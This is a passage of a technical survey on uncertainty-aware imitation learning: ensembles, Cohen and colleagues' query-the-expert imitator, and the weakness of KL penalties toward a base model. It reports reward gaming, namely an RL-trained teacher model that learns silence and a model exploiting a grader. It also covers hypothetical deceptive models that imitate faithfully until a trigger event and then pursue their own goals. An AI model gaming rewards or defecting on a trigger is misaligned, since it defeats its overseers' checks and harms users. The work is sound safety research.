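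The benchmark is also easy for any measure of coverage. Keller and colleagues found that it mainly tests whether a score can tell well-covered tasks from poorly covered ones. Within a task, chance variation between runs hid most of the differences that a detector should find, so they altered the camera images, instructions and robot states separately. Their scores detected most of these changes at least as well as the ensemble did, and separate scores for each input could show which input was unfamiliar. They also note that an unfamiliar input does not imply failure.

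A designer can also approximate an ensemble without training one. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the last layer's weights could vary while still fitting the data, then calculates how that variation would change the action. A generative policy reaches its action in n small steps. If different weights would shift every step in the same direction, the shifts add up, giving the action a variance of v. An earlier method, BayesDiff, wrongly treats the shifts as independent, so they partly cancel in its calculation and the variance falls to about v/n. Using more steps makes the action more accurate, but it also reduces the uncertainty BayesDiff reports, even though the weights are as uncertain as before.

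In a two-dimensional test with 100 steps, BayesDiff's variance estimate was 1/46 of the value found by sampling 4,000 sets of weights, while the corrected method's estimate was within 1% of that value. On three robot manipulation benchmarks, the corrected method matched or outperformed several other estimators that work with a single trained policy.

### Why an ensemble can be wrong together

The same arithmetic of shared and independent errors limits real ensembles. Suppose each member's error has a variance of v, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. For K members, the expected values are

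disagreement = v(1 − ρ)(K − 1)/K

squared error of the average prediction = v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

The table uses v = 0.04.

| Members | Correlation of errors | Disagreement | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.006 | 0.034 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.032 |

When the correlation between members' errors rises from 0 to 0.8, disagreement falls by four fifths while the error of the average prediction quadruples. Using ten times as many members changes neither figure much, because each new member also has the shared error.

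Ensemble members trained on the same data lack the same examples, and members with the same architecture tend to generalise to the missing cases in similar ways. Keller and colleagues cite several studies in which ensemble members converged to similar functions, and others in which single networks with a built-in measure of distance from the training data detected unfamiliar inputs at least as well as ensembles. A distance measure can flag the junction where all five driving models wrongly turn left, because it does not depend on their answers. It fails if the network's internal representation has discarded whatever makes the junction look new.

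Larger ensembles do not always help. DOSER added five dynamics models to its method and treated any prediction on which the five disagreed strongly as unreliable. This affected fewer than 5% of actions and brought no noticeable improvement on HalfCheetah. The paper suggests that a single model was already accurate enough there, or that five were too few. Upadhyay found that five value networks did worse than three, because disagreement rose and the method became too cautious. Part of that rise may come from how the variance is calculated, because if it is divided by the number of members, K, the factor (K − 1)/K alone makes it 20% larger with five members than with three.

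EDAC, an offline method that typically trains 10 to 50 value networks, averaged 92.9 on the nine tasks where UNIQ averaged 85.2, but Upadhyay estimates that it needs about ten times as much memory as UNIQ. The two methods differ in more than ensemble size, and Petrazzini and Antonelo found that larger ensembles did not stop DRIL's decline in the racing game.

Differences in what ensemble members observe may matter more than the number of members. In the sensor-fault experiments by Lemmel and colleagues, only the ensembles whose members used different sensors recovered from a shifted reading.

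## Acting only where plausible models of the expert agree: a theoretical guarantee

DAgger's bound assumes that the expert labels every state the imitator reaches and that episodes restart, so a car that ends up in a ditch gets another attempt. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops both assumptions. Its imitator starts without demonstrations and, at each step of a single unbroken sequence, chooses between acting and querying the expert. It uses a Bayesian posterior instead of a few trained networks, weighting every candidate model of the expert by how well that model has predicted the expert's actions so far.

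### The lowest probability that any plausible model gives

Each step has four parts:

1. Update the weights. Whenever the expert has acted, multiply each model's weight by the probability it gave to that action, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. The imitator's own actions don't count as evidence.
2. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
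3. Give each action the lowest probability that any retained model assigns to it.
4. These minimums sum to 1 or less. With the leftover probability, θ, query the expert, who then chooses the action.

With weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 and α = 0.05, the first three models stay and the fourth drops out, because 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1. The table applies steps 3 and 4 to three retained models and two actions.

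| Situation | Probabilities of (left, right) | Imitator goes left | Imitator goes right | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild disagreement | (0.7, 0.3), (0.6, 0.4), (0.8, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Strong disagreement | (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| All models expect a varied expert | (0.5, 0.5) from all three | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All models share an error | (0.95, 0.05) from all three | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |

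With two actions, θ equals the highest probability that any model assigns to "left" minus the lowest. It measures disagreement as the largest pairwise distance, but it sets the chance of a query directly, without a threshold. If the five driving models from the first section were the retained set, the imitator would query 4% of the time in the familiar bend and 80% of the time when half a metre off course. It would not query at the tree in the road if every model had learned that the expert passes on either side equally often.

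RIP's worst-case rule also takes a minimum over models, so one badly trained model can determine its choice of plan. But here a bad model loses its influence. If it starts with the same weight as the true model and gives probability 0.5 to actions the true model predicts with certainty, its relative weight halves with each query. With α = 0.00001, it drops out after 17 queries.

### What the theorems promise

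The guarantee depends on the true expert's policy being one of the retained models. The minimum for an action is then never higher than the expert's own probability of taking it. Adding the cases where the expert acts after a query gives

imitator's total probability of an action ≤ (1 + θ) × expert's probability of that action

If the expert in the second row of the table goes right 10% of the time, the action "right" happens with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, exactly 1.8 times the expert's probability. An action the expert never takes still has probability zero.

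These factors multiply over many steps. If θ never exceeds 0.05 in a run of 100 steps, any sequence of events is at most 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, times as likely as it would be if the expert were in control throughout. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance under the expert would then have a probability of at most about 131 in a million.

Cohen and colleagues prove three main results, in which w is the prior weight of the true model and A is the number of actions.

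The true model probably stays in the retained set. The chance that it ever drops out is at most α/w. The inverse of its posterior weight starts at 1/w and never rises on average, so it is unlikely ever to reach 1/α.

**Queries become rare.** The expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

s = A(24/w + 12)/α³

The expected number of queries in T steps is therefore at most s^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Queries may never stop, but the fraction of steps with a query falls towards zero as T grows.

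**Unlikely events stay unlikely.** Let p be the probability of some bad event within T steps if the expert acts throughout. The probability that the event happens under the imitator, with the true model retained throughout, is at most

T²s / [log(T²s/27p) − 3 log log(1 + T^(2/3)s^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3)))]³

This bound goes to zero as p does, but only about as fast as 1/(log 1/p)³. It is much weaker than the bound in the example with the factor of 131 because the query theorem limits θ only on average, so a rare accident might coincide with an unusually long period of uncertainty.

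For realistic numbers, the last two bounds are extremely loose. With two actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the chance of losing the true model is 1% and s is about 4.8 × 10¹⁹. The query bound then allows a query at every step for s steps, which is about 150 billion years at ten steps per second. Over 100 steps, the bound on the probability of a bad event drops below 1 only if the expert's probability of causing it is less than about 1 in 10 to the power of 34 million. The result for actions that the expert *never* takes is much more useful, since the imitator also never takes them unless the true model is lost.

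A toy example suggests that the algorithm does far better than the bounds. A travel agent chooses restaurants for three clients by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The imitator considers 531,441 models of the agent's preferences. A client quits once the recommendations clearly don't match the right pattern. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client quit, and the imitator made about 487 queries per run, although the theorem would have allowed a query at every step. A client needed a restaurant in about three-eighths of the steps, so the agent had to choose roughly 4% of the restaurants.

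### How much the guarantee assumes

The last row of the table shows why the true model has to be among the candidates. If the expert would turn right in that case, the imitator still never queries, so the minimum rule misses shared errors just as variance does. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that at least one retained model is correct.

In theory, the candidates could be all programs that run in linear time, with more prior weight on shorter programs. Even that list may not contain an exact model of a human driver, and Cohen and colleagues leave approximately correct models to future work. They also can't offer general guidance on α, which should be well below w, and the designer doesn't know w. No computer could come close to updating the weights of so many programs. The restaurant example avoids this problem because its 12 features are independent, so the program can track each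 one separately.

The bad-event theorem also requires that the expert and the environment respond the same way regardless of who chose earlier actions. A human supervisor who stops paying attention because the car rarely asks for help would violate this condition.

In an online post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen presented the result as a defence against candidate models that have goals of their own. Such a model might predict the expert correctly for years, then predict a harmful action at a moment that serves its goals. The minimum rule blocks that action as long as the retained set still includes an accurate model of the expert.

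One commenter replied with a case in which one of N equally weighted models is true and each of the others errs at a different step. Each query then removes only one wrong model, so the imitator needs about N queries, or 1/w. For a realistic model of a person, the commenter put w below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴. Cohen agreed that the number of queries can't grow more slowly than 1/w in this case, and that the proven bound is worse, but considered the case unrealistic because a single observation early in training would usually eliminate a large share of the wrong models.

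Another commenter sketched a rule that needs far fewer queries when there are two actions and the expert is deterministic. The designer must know an upper limit ε on the total prior weight of the deceptive models and a lower limit δ on the weight of the true one. The imitator acts if the models favouring one action outweigh the rest by more than ε, or if all the remaining models agree, and otherwise it queries the expert. At first, each query removes about half of the remaining weight. Once little more than ε is left, at most about ε/δ models remain, and each query removes at least one. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.0001, the total is around 20 queries, compared with up to 10,000 in the first commenter's case.

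Whether this is practical depends on ε/δ, which the first commenter thought could be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Cohen expected honest models to be simpler than deceptive ones, because a deceptive model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. The commenter answered that a program that derives the expert's behaviour by reasoning could be shorter than a direct description of it, but neither side had a proof. The commenter also noted that training a neural network resembles a search for one good model, so running many models would multiply the computation needed.

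Later theory takes a different approach to environments without restarts. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) defines each step's payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent maximises the product of these payoffs. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) let the agent transfer what it learns between similar states. They prove that the number of queries and the agent's performance shortfall both grow more slowly than T, even if some mistakes are irreversible.

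### Why a penalty towards an averaged imitator can be weak

Developers of language models also try to keep a system close to demonstrated behaviour. They first train a base model to predict human text, which is a form of imitation, and then use reinforcement learning to increase a reward. A penalty discourages the agent from departing from the base model. It is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of

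log(agent's probability of an action / base model's probability of it)

over the actions the agent takes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this penalty can fail if the base model is a Bayesian average over models of the expert. Suppose one model has a weight of 0.01 and assigns probability 1 to the expert taking some odd action, while all the others give that action a probability of 0.001. The average probability is about 0.011, so an agent that always takes the odd action incurs a penalty of about 4.5 nats. Whatever the other models predict, the average cannot fall below 0.01, so the penalty cannot exceed log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

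Repeating the action adds almost nothing to the penalty. The base model treats the agent's previous actions as evidence about how the expert behaves, so after one odd action the odd model has about 91% of the weight. The average probability of the whole sequence is still at least 0.01, so the total penalty for 100 odd actions is at most 4.6 nats. If the penalty used the minimum over the models instead, each odd action would add log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and 100 of them would add 691 nats.

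The main theorem extends this argument to a base model that averages over all computer programs, again with more weight on shorter ones. For every program that predicts the expert, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some event first happens, then predicts whatever earns the most reward. Such a program might predict careful driving until the first green ambulance appears. No data recorded before that event can distinguish the two programs. If the extra instructions take 100 bits, the longer program keeps at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the shorter one's weight, and an agent that follows it diverges from the base model by at most 69 nats over its whole life.

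More demonstrations hardly help, because new events that can be described in few instructions keep occurring. An agent can imitate the expert until such an event occurs and save its KL budget for then. This matters if the reward is imperfect and the policies that maximise it are harmful.

Changing the distance measure does not solve the problem. A limit on total variation distance would let an agent take a disastrous action with a small probability, even if the base model were a perfect copy of the expert. KL divergence at least becomes infinite if the agent might take an action to which the base model gives zero probability. Cohen and colleagues therefore keep the KL divergence and replace the averaged imitator with the minimum rule. While the true model is in the retained set, the minimum is never above the expert's probability, so the agent's divergence from the minimum is at least as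 large as its divergence from the expert. Any limit on the first therefore also holds for the second. If no action fits within the limit, the agent has to stop or query the expert.

### A teacher that learns to say nothing

To test the weakness on a real model, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, as both the base model and a simulated student. The agent played a teacher and was rewarded when the student's replies were positive, as scored by a separate sentiment model. Each conversation had 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the agent's total KL budget was 10 or 20 nats.

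The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so mutual silence is a simple way to collect steady rewards. The first few empty messages used much of the agents' budget, and later ones used little, as the theory predicts. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's transcript better than the 10-nat agent's in 85% of pairs and better than the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

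Doubling the conversation's length halved the budget per token but did not make silence less frequent. With a budget of 20 nats, silence became more frequent because more of the conversation came after the switch. A limit on the average divergence per token can therefore look strict and still allow a complete change in behaviour.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can switch to any behaviour that the base model produces at least once in 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think that persistently silent teachers are rarer than that in human text, but they did not measure how often they occur. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can amplify simple behaviour that its base model considers unlikely while staying within a small budget. It doesn't involve waiting for a new event or test the minimum rule.

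A strong enough penalty can still prevent unwanted behaviour, but it can also limit what the model learns. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained a small language model on programming problems with a grader that it could exploit. Without a penalty, the exploitation rate reached 49.8%. A heavier KL penalty reduced this rate, but also kept accuracy within 3 percentage points of its level before training, so most of the benefit of training disappeared.

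On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* similarly objected that the minimum rule works only until someone wants an AI to do what the demonstrator could not, such as cure malaria by steps no person would think of. The paper accepts that staying close to human behaviour may limit superhuman performance. Another commenter suggested applying the penalty to summaries of a conversation as well as to single tokens, since a silent teacher would look odd in a summary. Nobody in the discussion reported testing this.

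### Towards a practical version

An ensemble could be used to approximate the retained set. Cohen and colleagues call this a possible step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant explanations of the data. Five networks with the same architecture and training data are unlikely to meet that standard.

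Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, derive a closely related rule from work on copyright protection. Their algorithm picks one of k models at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k. After R rejections it abstains. With s = 1 and R = 1, the algorithm returns each output with exactly the lowest probability that any model gives it, and abstains with the remaining probability. For the first row of the earlier table, the result is again 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

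For any set of harmful outputs, the algorithm's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The algorithm doesn't need to know which models those are, and the guarantee doesn't require a true model of the expert. In the example, a second attempt would cut abstention from 20% to 4% but double the bound on the risk.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling with three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. With s = 2, consensus sampling returned none in 30 prompts, and abstention fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. The test was easy because the source that hid the numbers gave its own image a probability of 1, which made the image stand out.

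There are so many ways to phrase a long answer that two harmless language models rarely give similar probabilities to the same text, so the algorithm almost always abstains. The method is better suited to short, constrained outputs, such as a choice among a few steering commands. Kalai and colleagues did not test it on imitation or on sequences of actions.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the algorithm so that it abstains less often. If every attempt fails, the program flips a coin to decide whether to return one of the better-scoring outputs it rejected. That may suit a chatbot whose users dislike refusals, but an imitator that can query the expert instead has less reason to accept a rejected action.
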